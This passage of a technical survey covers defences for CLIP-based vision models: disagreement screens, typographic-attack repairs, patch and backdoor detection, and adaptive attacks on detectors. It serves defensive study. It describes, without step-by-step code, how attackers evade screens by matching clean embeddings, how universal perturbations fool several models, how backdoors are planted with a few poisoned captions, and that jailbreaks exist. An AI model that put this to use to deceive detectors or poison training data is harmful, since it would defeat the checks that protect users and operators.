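Most of the scores described so far don't use the downstream classifier's answer. A screen can also compare that answer with the image's position in the joint embedding space. If the classifier labels a photograph "corgi" but CLIP's embedding of it is closest to the prompt for "beagle", at least one of the models is wrong, possibly because someone tampered with the image. The comparison is useful because an attack that fools one model may not fool another.

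The downstream classifier has to be separate from the encoder. CLIP's own zero-shot classifier computes its answer from the same embedding, so its answer would always agree with the embedding.

### Multi-Shield

Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, combine an image classifier with CLIP's zero-shot prediction for the same image. Their system, Multi-Shield, returns the classifier's label if CLIP chooses the same one and otherwise rejects the image. The rule uses the score

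R = (max over i of sᵢ) − sⱼ

where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class i, and j is the classifier's answer. If the similarities are 0.28 for "beagle" and 0.22 for "corgi", and the classifier answers "corgi", R is 0.06. Multi-Shield rejects every image with R above zero, so a narrow disagreement counts as much as a wide one.

Villani and colleagues tested 13 classifiers on six datasets. Nine of the classifiers were adversarially trained, because they wanted to combine adversarial training with rejection. They ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

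The results depend on an unusual definition of robust accuracy, which counts a crafted image as a success if the system either classifies it correctly or rejects it. A system that rejected everything would score 100%, but on clean images a rejection counts as an error. The table shows one or two classifiers per dataset. The figure before the slash is for the classifier alone, and the figure after it is for the classifier with Multi-Shield.

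| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Crafted images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 91.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 93.7% / 91.6% | 65.6% / 88.4% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 75.1% / 67.1% | 27.0% / 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | Ordinary | 96.5% / 90.1% | 0.0% / 94.8% | 94.8% |
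| Food-101 | Ordinary | 86.2% / 83.4% | 0.0% / 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | Ordinary | 91.3% / 88.2% | 0.5% / 97.8% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 97.8% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 99.2% | 99.2% |

The CIFAR-10 results are not strictly zero-shot, because the CLIP image encoder had extra training on that dataset.

Adversarial training can give the operator correct answers under attack, which rejection cannot. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets every crafted image wrong, so Multi-Shield can only reject them, while the adversarially trained classifier still classifies 65.0% correctly.

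However, Multi-Shield stops a smaller share of the wrong answers when the classifier is adversarially trained. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier alone mislabels 34.4% of attacked images. With Multi-Shield, 11.6% still get through with a wrong label, so the screen stops about two-thirds of the errors, compared with about 85% for the ImageNet classifier and 92% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 one. The images on which a robust classifier fails may be hard ones that CLIP also gets wrong. Or fooling such a classifier may take a perturbation that resembles the wrong class, which would affect CLIP too. Repeating the test only on images that both models classify correctly before the attack would help distinguish these explanations.

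Checking a classifier's answer against a second model does not always work better than examining the classifier alone. Villani and colleagues compared Multi-Shield with Deep Neural Rejection, which looks for unusual values in several of the classifier's layers. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection had a robust accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 91.9% for Multi-Shield. On an adversarially trained classifier, Multi-Shield did much better, at 91.7% compared with 76.3%.

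### The cost of disagreement

The classifier and CLIP also disagree on some clean images. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of clean images and CLIP on 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong label. They then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of clean images, so the screen rejects the other 28%.

In 18% of cases the classifier was right and CLIP was wrong, so rejecting the image discards a correct answer. In the other 10% the classifier was wrong, so the rejection prevents an error even though nobody tampered with the image.

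Villani and colleagues measure false rejections by the drop in clean accuracy, which would be 18 percentage points in this example, not 28. For the ImageNet classifier in the table, the drop is 8.0 points. The classifier is wrong on another 24.9% of clean images, and Multi-Shield may also reject any number of those, so it rejects between 8.0% and 32.9% of clean images.

The cost also depends on whether the two models fail on the same images. The table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80%.

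| Errors of the two models | Both right | Same wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same image | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Independent, with different wrong labels | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| CLIP fails on all images the classifier gets wrong, with different labels | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| CLIP fails on all images the classifier gets wrong, with the same labels | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors reduce the number of rejections, but in the last row none of the classifier's own mistakes gets caught.

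The two models' errors on real images seem to be correlated. The CLIP model that Villani and colleagues used for ImageNet comes from a family whose best reported zero-shot accuracy is 81.8%, and the classifier's accuracy was 75.1%. If their errors were independent, both models would be right on at most 61.4% of the images, but both were right on 67.1%.

An operator can reject fewer correct labels by using a looser rule, such as accepting the classifier's label if it is among CLIP's five best matches. If those five include the right class for 95% of clean images, and errors are still independent, the share of clean images whose correct label is rejected falls from 18% to 4.5%. Rejecting only when R exceeds a small positive threshold has a similar effect. Both rules make it easier to pass off a beagle as a basset hound, because CLIP probably ranks the two breeds close together. An attack that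 can succeed with any wrong class may well produce a similar one, so a looser rule could miss many adversarial images.

No rule helps much if CLIP cannot do the task. If CLIP's accuracy were 40%, the example's strict rule would reject 64% of clean images. CLIP performs poorly on traffic signs and lymph node tumours, so this screen is unsuitable for some of the specialised classifiers that most need one. Villani and colleagues also point out that CLIP cannot match images to uninformative labels such as "Class 1".

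### MirrorCheck

A model that describes images in sentences has no class label to compare. Fares and colleagues designed MirrorCheck in 2024 for such models, and it works as follows:

1. The protected model describes the incoming image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a new image from the description.
3. One or more image encoders embed both images, and the screen averages the cosine similarities.
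4. The screen flags the incoming image if the average is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the model describe a beagle as a bus, the picture generated from that description shows a bus, and its embedding should be far from the original image's embedding. For a classifier, the predicted class replaces the description.

Comparing the description directly with the image in CLIP would take much less computation. Fares and colleagues argue against it because vision-language models often treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. In their tests, the direct comparison was only 51% to 62% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. This may be partly because several of the attacks use a CLIP-like model to move the image towards the content of the false description, in which case CLIP would tend to score that description as a good match.

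A vote among five vision-language models did little better, at 57% to 70%. Models can describe the same clean picture in different words, so differences between descriptions are weak evidence of an attack.

The 2026 version of MirrorCheck picks the image generator and encoders at random and adds noise to the encoders' weights to make the screen harder to predict. Its accuracy ranged from 67% to 99% across 12 combinations of model and attack. The tests used equal numbers of clean and crafted images, so accuracy is the average of the share of crafted images caught and the share of clean images passed. The lowest accuracy, 67% on the model MiniGPT-4, could mean that MirrorCheck caught 67% of the crafted images and flagged 33% of the clean ones. Three competing detectors reached 85% in that test.

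MirrorCheck's accuracy on two ordinary classifiers was between 72% and 86%, depending on the attack and settings. A class name is a very short description, so an image generated from "beagle" can differ from the original photograph in pose, background and lighting. This probably makes the two images less similar even when the photograph is clean.

The procedure takes about 15 seconds per image, mostly to generate the picture and compare the embeddings. Fares and colleagues report that reducing the generation from 50 steps to 10 cuts the total to 1.2 seconds but makes detection slightly worse.

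#### Later tests and alternatives

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested MirrorCheck on jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. MirrorCheck's average AUROC over five attacks was 55% for LLaVA, 49% for Qwen2.5-VL and 58% for CogVLM. Three of the attacks manipulate the prompt instead of perturbing the image. A jailbreak also need not change how the model describes the image, and MirrorCheck cannot detect it if the description still fits.

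More worryingly, MirrorCheck can detect the same attack well on one protected model and poorly on another. For VAJM, which does perturb the image, its AUROC was 93% on LLaVA but 62% on CogVLM and 36% on Qwen2.5-VL.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) criticises earlier detectors, including MirrorCheck, because their tests often left out the newest attacks. Its proposed detector, SAEgis, counts how many of 256 internal features associated with attacks an image activates, instead of comparing answers, and sets the threshold on clean images. The version that combines three layers usually kept precision and recall above 90% when the type of image changed. When the attack changed, a version that used only the layer feeding the language model performed much worse, but one that used an early vision layer still worked well. Unlike MirrorCheck,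 SAEgis needs access to the protected model's internals.

### Whether attacks transfer between the models

Screening by disagreement works only if the two models do not share the weakness that the attack exploits. A crafted image gets past Multi-Shield only if both models assign it the same wrong label. If an attack changes the classifier's answer from "beagle" to "corgi" and CLIP's to "poodle", both are wrong, but the screen still rejects the image because their labels differ.

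Most of the evidence favours this check when the attack was computed against a classifier. In Multi-Shield's own tests, AutoAttack images made for ordinary classifiers rarely led CLIP to the same wrong label. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) also describes CLIP as resilient to images crafted for other models, but its evidence is indirect and comes from FGSM. By contrast, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 reduced CLIP's accuracy more than that of standard models. That result does not show how often CLIP would have agreed with the classifier's wrong answer.

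Attacks computed on CLIP are a greater threat. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used one public CLIP model to compute a single perturbation that pushes many different images towards a chosen class. They compare the movement of the image embedding with the difference between two text embeddings:

cos( f(x + δ) − f(x), g(target) − g(original) )

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder and δ is the perturbation. The attack increases this similarity for the target class relative to other classes. Random changes of scale, rotation and position keep δ from depending too closely on one model. The attacker needs the class names and some public images, but not the classifier or its training data.

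The perturbation made separate classifiers, trained in the ordinary way, choose the target class in up to 85.1% of cases on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained classifier might resist better. Because the attack moves CLIP's embedding of the image towards the name of the target class, CLIP will probably often give the same wrong answer as the classifier, and Multi-Shield would then accept the image. An attacker who also has access to the classifier could optimise against both models at once.

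Using a different version of CLIP for the screen offers limited protection. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations that transfer across CLIP models, datasets and tasks. They are a particular problem if the protected model is also built on a CLIP encoder, because one perturbation may then fool both the model and the screen. A second model with a different architecture and training data seems safer, but Xu and colleagues' perturbations also misled commercial systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, with success rates of up to 80%.

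The defender could also replace ordinary CLIP with an adversarially trained encoder such as FARE, and Villani and colleagues suggest adversarially training Multi-Shield's CLIP model as future work. However, *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that FARE and similar encoders were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on clean images from datasets other than ImageNet, so the screen would probably reject more clean images from those datasets.

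## Misleading text and hidden triggers

An attacker can fool a model such as CLIP with a misleading word on an object, a visible patch in the scene, or a pattern that the model was trained to respond to. Researchers tested most of the screens described so far only on small pixel changes, so their results may not apply to these attacks.

### Typographic attacks

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts misleading text in the picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) shows a picture of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" is written across it. The attacker needs no gradients or access to the model, and can add the text with a pen and a sticky note.

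The attack works because CLIP has learned to recognize written words in images. Captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the image, such as the name on a shop sign, so training moves the embedding of a picture containing a word towards the text embedding of that word. A note reading "corgi" on a photograph of a beagle can therefore make "corgi" the best match.

The attacker can also choose a word that is likely to mislead CLIP. *Less is More* (2023) describes a test set in which each ImageNet picture carries the name of the class that CLIP most often confuses with the right one.

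A classifier trained only on class labels is unlikely to respond to the words on the note, so the attack mainly threatens systems built on CLIP. The note could also make Multi-Shield reject a correct classification, because it may change CLIP's label but not the classifier's. If the protected model is also built on CLIP, both may label the image "corgi", and Multi-Shield would then accept it.

### Why distance scores may miss the text

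Photographs with writing are common in CLIP's training data and also appear in ordinary test sets. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports watermarks and copyright tags in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The embedding of a beagle photographed with a note reading "corgi" may therefore be close to those of clean photographs of labels and signs, or of corgis, so its nearest-neighbour distance may be normal.

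The result probably depends on the clean reference set. If the images in that set contain no text, the beagle with the note may stand out, but so may a harmless photograph with a price tag, because a distance score doesn't measure whether text is misleading.

A misleading word written in an image strengthens the image's match to one class name, so scores based on class names may miss it for the same reason they miss confident attacks.

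These are expectations, because a brief search found no published test of embedding OOD scores on typographic images.

### Separating text from objects inside the encoder

Most research on typographic attacks tries to correct CLIP's prediction. The tests often use the same three sets of photographs, and most of the pictures show an everyday object with the wrong name on a sticky note. Azuma and Matsui introduced the largest set, RTA-100, in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023). RTA-100 has 1,000 images in 100 categories, Disentangling has about 180 images, and PAINT has 110. An accuracy of 60% on PAINT has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so small differences on that set are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

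**MirrorCLIP.** Wang, Yang and colleagues presented this method in *CLIP in Mirror* in 2024. A mirrored dog still looks like a dog, but a mirrored word is usually nonsense. The method computes the embedding X of the image and the embedding X_f of its mirror image, then compares them number by number. The mask M is 1 where the sign stays the same and 0 where it changes. The repaired embedding is

X_v = X_f + M ⊙ X

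where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The mirror image supplies an embedding without readable text. The other term is there in case the attacker has written the word backwards, which would make it readable in the mirror image.

CLIP's vision transformer divides an image into small squares and keeps a vector for each. Components called attention heads copy information from these squares into one summary vector, which becomes the image embedding. Hufe and colleagues found that a few heads in the second half of the network draw mainly on squares containing text. Their method, **Dyslexify**, ranks the heads by the share of attention that falls on text and switches them off in that order, skipping any that do not help and stopping before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, it switches off 8 of 144 heads.

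**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for features that were more active when an image contained added text. They set 495 of the 49,152 features to zero, which reduced ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

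Liu and colleagues learn a separate set of features for every attention head in the last fifth of the network. Images that activate a text feature often have nothing in common except writing, so their CLIP embeddings are not very similar. The method treats heads whose features show this pattern as text-reading heads, and it needs no class labels to find them. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered average accuracy on attacked images in three of the five models, so the choice of heads matters.

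The table shows accuracy on attacked images before and after each repair.

| Method | Model | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCLIP | ViT-B/32 | 46.7% / 64.9% | – | – | 47.4% / 68.7% |
| Dyslexify | ViT-L | 54.4% / 71.0% | 61.8% / 76.4% | 50.6% / 60.6% | 55.6% / 69.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | ViT-B/32 | 66% / 72% | 63% / 67% | 54% / 79% | 61% / 73% |
| Dictionary for each head | Mean of five models | 55.1% / 69.9% | 55.1% / 70.9% | 45.6% / 82.4% | 51.9% / 74.4% |

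MirrorCLIP's cells for PAINT and Disentangling are empty because the published results for the two appear to be swapped, which does not affect the average. Gains are hard to compare between studies because the two ViT-B/32 models differ by 19 percentage points on RTA-100 before any repair. Liu and colleagues also ran Dyslexify on their own five models, and it averaged 66.1% on RTA-100, 70.9% on PAINT and 63.7% on Disentangling. Their own method clearly outperformed Dyslexify only on Disentangling.

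Blurring any text in an image before passing the image to CLIP is a much simpler repair and may work just as well. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the writing. On ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, blurring it raised the accuracy of ViT-L from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify. Blurring also beat Dyslexify on the four other models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 percentage points. The added words were in printed fonts, however, and handwriting might be harder to detect.

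Repairs can restore much of the accuracy that specialised systems lose to misleading text. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model for skin lesions, and adding text to the images reduced its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. The repair method Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. However, the repaired encoder reads text poorly. On a word-recognition test, the accuracy of ViT-B fell by 30.5 percentage points to 25.0%.

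### Repairing an answer or flagging an image

All of these methods correct the prediction, and none was designed to screen images. Three of them also produce a score for each image that an operator could use to flag it, but only Hufe and colleagues measured how well such a score separates the images.

The attention that one head in ViT-B gives to image patches separated ordinary ImageNet-100 images from copies with added words, with an AUROC of 88.7%. Many of the ordinary images with high attention values contained watermarks or copyright tags, so the head detects text in general and would raise false alarms on harmless text.

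A linear classifier trained for the same task reached an AUROC of 100%, but it had learned superficial features of the artificially added words. It did not flag much of the real writing in ordinary pictures, which avoids false alarms but means it might also miss a real sticky note.

MirrorCLIP suggests another flag, a stability score that measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image. Averaged over ten datasets, the similarity fell from 0.985 to 0.823 when Wang and colleagues added text to the images. The highest average for any dataset with text was 0.881 and the lowest without text was 0.972, though scores for individual images could still overlap. They did not report an AUROC for detecting text this way. Writing the word backwards would not help an attacker, because the same two images are compared either way, but a word that looks the same in a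 mirror, such as "mom", could go undetected.

Liu and colleagues offer a third possibility. In one version of their method, a text-reading head is switched off only if its output for the current image is unusually large:

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Here φ is the size of the head's output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on clean images without text, and θ is a threshold. This version reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 69.9% to 67.7%. An operator could flag every image that triggers the rule, but the accuracy figures do not give the false alarm rate, because switching off a head often leaves the answer unchanged.

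This flag would probably respond to harmless writing too. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, a related score ranked the heads in almost the same order as before, with a correlation of 0.98 on ViT-B/16.

Flagging an image only when its text changes the predicted class would be more useful. The operator could blur any detected text, classify the image again and flag it if the class differs. A watermark should rarely change the class, but a note reading "corgi" on a beagle often would. The check would also flag some harmless images, such as a photo of a tin that is recognisable only by its label. None of the tests described here measures how well this check works.

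### Visible patches

An adversarial patch is a visible area with a pattern that the attacker has computed to control the model's answer. The attacker can print it as a sticker and put it on a real object. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), patches usually have different textures from natural images.

PatchZero, one of the defences in the survey, uses this difference to find the patch pixel by pixel. It fills the patch with the average colour and passes the image to the downstream model. This corrects the model's answer, and the operator could also flag any image in which PatchZero finds a patch.

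In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) search a database of known attacks for patches and images similar to the one being screened, then give the results to a large vision-language model, which decides whether the image contains an adversarial patch. The system was up to 95% accurate with an open model, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, and 98% accurate with Gemini 2.0. The stored examples may help less with a patch that looks unlike any of them.

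Neither method uses an OOD score on the image embedding, and a brief search found no direct test of such scores on visible patches. How well they would detect patches is hard to predict. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a CLIP input of 224 × 224, but a patch computed against CLIP is designed to have a large effect on the embedding. A patch computed against a separate classifier may affect CLIP no more than an ordinary colourful sticker.

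### Backdoor triggers

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to some training images and usually giving them a false label or caption. The trained model works normally unless an image contains the trigger.

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, planted backdoors in CLIP models trained on about 3 million image-caption pairs. They added a trigger to 1,500 images and replaced those images' captions with ones about bananas. When the trigger was a small visible patch, the model classified 99.9% of ImageNet images containing it as bananas. They cite earlier work in which as few as 75 poisoned pairs out of 3 million were enough to plant a backdoor.

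#### Which model contains the backdoor

A trigger can move an image's embedding much further in a poisoned encoder than in a clean one. Bansal and colleagues blended a trigger into 500 images and measured the squared distance between the embeddings of each original and its triggered copy. The average was 1.62 in the poisoned encoder (a cosine similarity of 0.19) and 0.4 in a clean one (0.80).

In a plot of the poisoned model's embeddings, the triggered pictures formed a cluster far from the originals, so a distance score might detect them. However, a nearest-neighbour score could pass them if they are close to real pictures of bananas. The plot does not show whether they are, because the 500 originals came from many ImageNet classes and can have included very few bananas.

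*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) argues that backdoors in CLIP's image encoder are harder to detect than those in ordinary classifiers, because a small or natural-looking trigger can cause a disproportionately large shift in the embedding.

Some backdoors barely change the image embedding. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies CLIP models in which an attacker has tampered with prompt tuning. The backdoor works by changing the text embeddings, and the image embeddings of clean and triggered pictures largely overlap, so a screen that uses only the image embedding would probably miss triggered images. CLIP-Inspector instead checks the model by searching for a perturbation that acts as a trigger for each class. It reports whether the model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets, but it does not screen individual images.

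#### Checking captions before training

A defender can also use captions to check training data. If a picture of a beagle has a caption about a banana, a clean CLIP model should give the pair a low similarity, and the defender can remove it. This filter would miss an attack that adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. Bansal and colleagues tested such an attack, and it still succeeded on 83.6% of triggered pictures.

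Their own defence repairs the model by training it further on 100,000 clean pairs, with an added objective that brings altered copies of the same image, or of the same text, closer together. This reduced the average squared distance between clean and triggered images from 1.62 to 0.57.

#### Detecting triggers that were absent from training

Stein and colleagues' prompt-tuned detector flags individual images using a clean CLIP model, and it needs no access to the model that may contain the backdoor. The table shows its accuracy on each of the six trigger types after training on the other five, where guessing would give 50%.

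| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.10% | 94.89% | 76.54% |
| Trojan square | 96.44% | 95.72% | 78.54% |
| ℓ2-inv | 93.85% | 94.41% | 78.81% |
| ℓ0-inv | 96.45% | 86.99% | 73.68% |
| BadNets square | 75.45% | 85.03% | 70.85% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.89% | 60.42% | 62.75% |

The average was about 86% on each dataset, but detection nearly failed on BadNets pixels, a trigger that changes only a few pixels. Stein and colleagues suggest that such a small change barely affects the image embedding. In their plot, the clean and triggered embeddings overlapped heavily.

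The high results for the two Trojan triggers may overstate how well the detector handles a new attack. When one trigger was left out of training, the other, which comes from the same attack method, was still included. Leaving out both would be a stricter test. The last column shows that a detector trained on one kind of picture can lose much of its accuracy on another.

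## When the attacker knows the screen

Most of the results so far come from attacks designed without regard to the screen. Adaptive attacks are designed to evade the screen as well as fool the model. Researchers have run few adaptive attacks against CLIP-based screens, and detection usually fell sharply in the tests described here.

### Images with the same embedding

A score computed only from an image's embedding cannot distinguish two images with the same embedding. This applies to nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, maximum concept matching and A4D's weighted sum over ten prompts. Changing the threshold, the prompts or the reference set does not help, nor does training a network on the embedding.

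CLIP typically reduces an image's 150,528 colour values to 512 numbers, so many different images must have nearly the same embedding. Evading the screen depends on how closely a crafted image's embedding can match a clean image's within the perturbation budget. The match need not be exact, because any score on the clean side of the threshold passes.

If the protected model is CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, an attacker can both fool it and pass the screen by giving a beagle photograph the embedding of a clean corgi photograph. The altered photograph then gets the label "corgi" and a normal score. If the protected model is a separate classifier, the attacker can craft an image that fools it but keeps the embedding of the original beagle photograph, which already has a normal score.

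Some screens use more than one embedding. GeoDetect computes LID at several layers, and stability scores also use the embeddings of altered copies of the image. Such a screen still can't separate two images that match in every measurement it uses, though this is a stricter condition than matching in one embedding.

Two early studies measured how easily an attacker can disguise images of unfamiliar subjects. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that a perturbation budget of only 1/255 cut the AUROC of zero-shot detection with CLIP from 94.68% to below 10%. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attacked a CLIP model with 1.8 billion parameters and reduced its detection to about chance level, from 87.6% to 50.3% with nearest-neighbour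 similarity and from 94.2% to 49.5% with a score based on class names.

The second result illustrates the limit directly, because the attack only made each image's embedding resemble that of a randomly chosen normal image. Both scores failed, even though the attack used neither. Adaloglou and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the result does not show how close a match is possible within 8/255. Fort limited the perturbation tightly but tested only 128 manipulated images.

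The choice of score can still matter. On a vision transformer trained for CIFAR-100, Fort found that attacks with the same budget reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 97.98% to 41.33%, but reduced the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance only from 97.11% to 71.84%. The relative score is the Mahalanobis distance minus the image's distance to the normal data as a whole. Fort used an iterative form of FGSM, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

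### GeoDetect's adaptive tests

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on k-NN and LID in image-text retrieval. Their attacker knows the embedding model, the score and the calibration rule, and accounts for the score when crafting the image. The attacker does not know which clean images the screen will use for comparison, so the researchers used separate reference batches for crafting and testing.

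The table shows AUROC for attacks on the image embedding. The figure before the slash is for an attack that ignores the screen, and the figure after it is for the adaptive attack.

| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, MS-COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 99.99% / 67.82% | 99.97% / 74.47% | 98.45% / 83.81% | 99.54% / 93.14% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100% / 61.16% | 100% / 68.44% | 99.37% / 31.56% | 99.98% / 83.82% |
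| ALBEF | 99.75% / 51.38% | 98.54% / 71.53% | 94.99% / 71.78% | 91.80% / 89.86% |
| TCL | 96.10% / 51.27% | 98.01% / 74.19% | 90.88% / 77.15% | 89.32% / 88.70% |

The paper's conclusion that GeoDetect "remains robust under this challenging setting" fairly describes LID on MS-COCO, where the AUROC stays above 83%, but not k-NN, which is close to chance for ALBEF and TCL on Flickr30k. For CLIP with a vision transformer on Flickr30k, LID scores the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one in more than two-thirds of the pairs.

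Even an AUROC of 84% would be poor for screening. If the scores of clean and crafted images followed normal distributions with the same spread, catching 95% of the crafted images would require flagging about 60% of the clean ones.

The adaptive attacks were probably not the strongest possible. When the target was TCL's merged embedding, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. On MS-COCO, the AUROC rose from 33.89% to 74.04% for k-NN and from 83.95% to 94.64% for LID. An attacker who knows the screen can always use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack cannot be easier to detect than that. The adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL also used smaller reference batches, which may explain part of the rise. The worst-case AUROC for the other attacks could also be lower than the table shows.

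AUROC does not measure how many of the adaptive images still fooled the model. An attack can lower AUROC by barely changing the images, but images changed so little may be harmless.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested selective gradient descent, an attack they consider stronger, and again describe GeoDetect as robust. They use the same word for the results in the table, so that word alone does not show how well the screen performed against this attack.

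### A comparison of five detectors

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their response-profile detector with the four scores that GeoDetect uses. They crafted separate images against each detector, including that detector in the attack's optimisation. They used a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The table shows the mean AUROC over the PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
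|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| KDE | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| LID | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Response profiles | 79.3% | 83.8% |

Response profiles had the highest AUROC against every attack on both datasets, ranging from 76.9% to 86.0%. When the attacker ignored the detector, their mean AUROC over the same three attacks was 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on STL-10. The attacker's knowledge of the detector therefore lowered the mean by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on STL-10.

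The paper does not give the number of steps in the detector-aware attack, how the attack balanced its two aims, or how many images still fooled CLIP, so it is hard to tell how strong these attacks were. The comparison is fair only if the attack was optimised equally well against every detector. The response profile combines 43 features from four versions of the image, so it may be harder to optimise against than a single distance, in which case a weak attack would make the detector look more robust than it is.

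The two papers' results for LID also conflict. LID usually held up better than k-NN in GeoDetect's adaptive tests, but it has the lowest mean here. The papers use different tasks and encoders, and they may also differ in the layers used for LID and the strength of the attacks.

The results given earlier for A4D and Multi-Shield come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they do not measure resistance to an attacker who also uses CLIP. A4D's design is concerning because its score is the embedding's position along one direction, so to evade it an attacker only has to keep one number within the normal range.

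### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

A screen has an advantage over a classifier because it can reject a doubtful image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited. If a system can detect every attack up to some perturbation size, one can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size.

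The proof concerns a classifier that can also reject images. Tramèr calls it robust on a photograph if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of photographs on which it is robust.

Suppose such a system has a budget of 8/255. A classifier without a reject option can use it as follows:

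1. Give the incoming image to the system. If the system accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of it for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker alters a beagle photograph by at most 4/255, and the system is robust on the clean photograph. If the system accepts the altered image, it must label it "beagle". If the system rejects the altered image, the search must find an accepted image within 4/255 of it, because the clean photograph is one. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 from the altered image, and so at most 8/255 from the clean photograph. The system correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the answer is again "beagle".

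The idea comes from error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. Suppose a classifier is robust at 4/255, and a detector rejects every image that has a differently labelled image within 4/255. The detector then rejects any crafted image that is 8/255 from a clean photograph and has the wrong label. The image halfway between the two is within 4/255 of the clean photograph, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within 4/255 of the crafted image, which has a different label, so the detector rejects the crafted image. The detector also rejects clean photographs on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

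#### The assumption of unlimited computation

Both constructions require searching every image within the budget, which is not feasible for a neural network, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier. It also does not rule out that robust classification is easy with unlimited computing power, in which case robust detection could be possible without a breakthrough in practical classifiers.

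Tramèr doubts this, because current evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much lower robust accuracy on new ones. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr concludes that a claim of robust detection at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim of robust classification at 4/255.

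Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

#### What published detection rates would imply

Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would have implied a classifier more robust than the best known at the time, if they had held for every attack within the budget.

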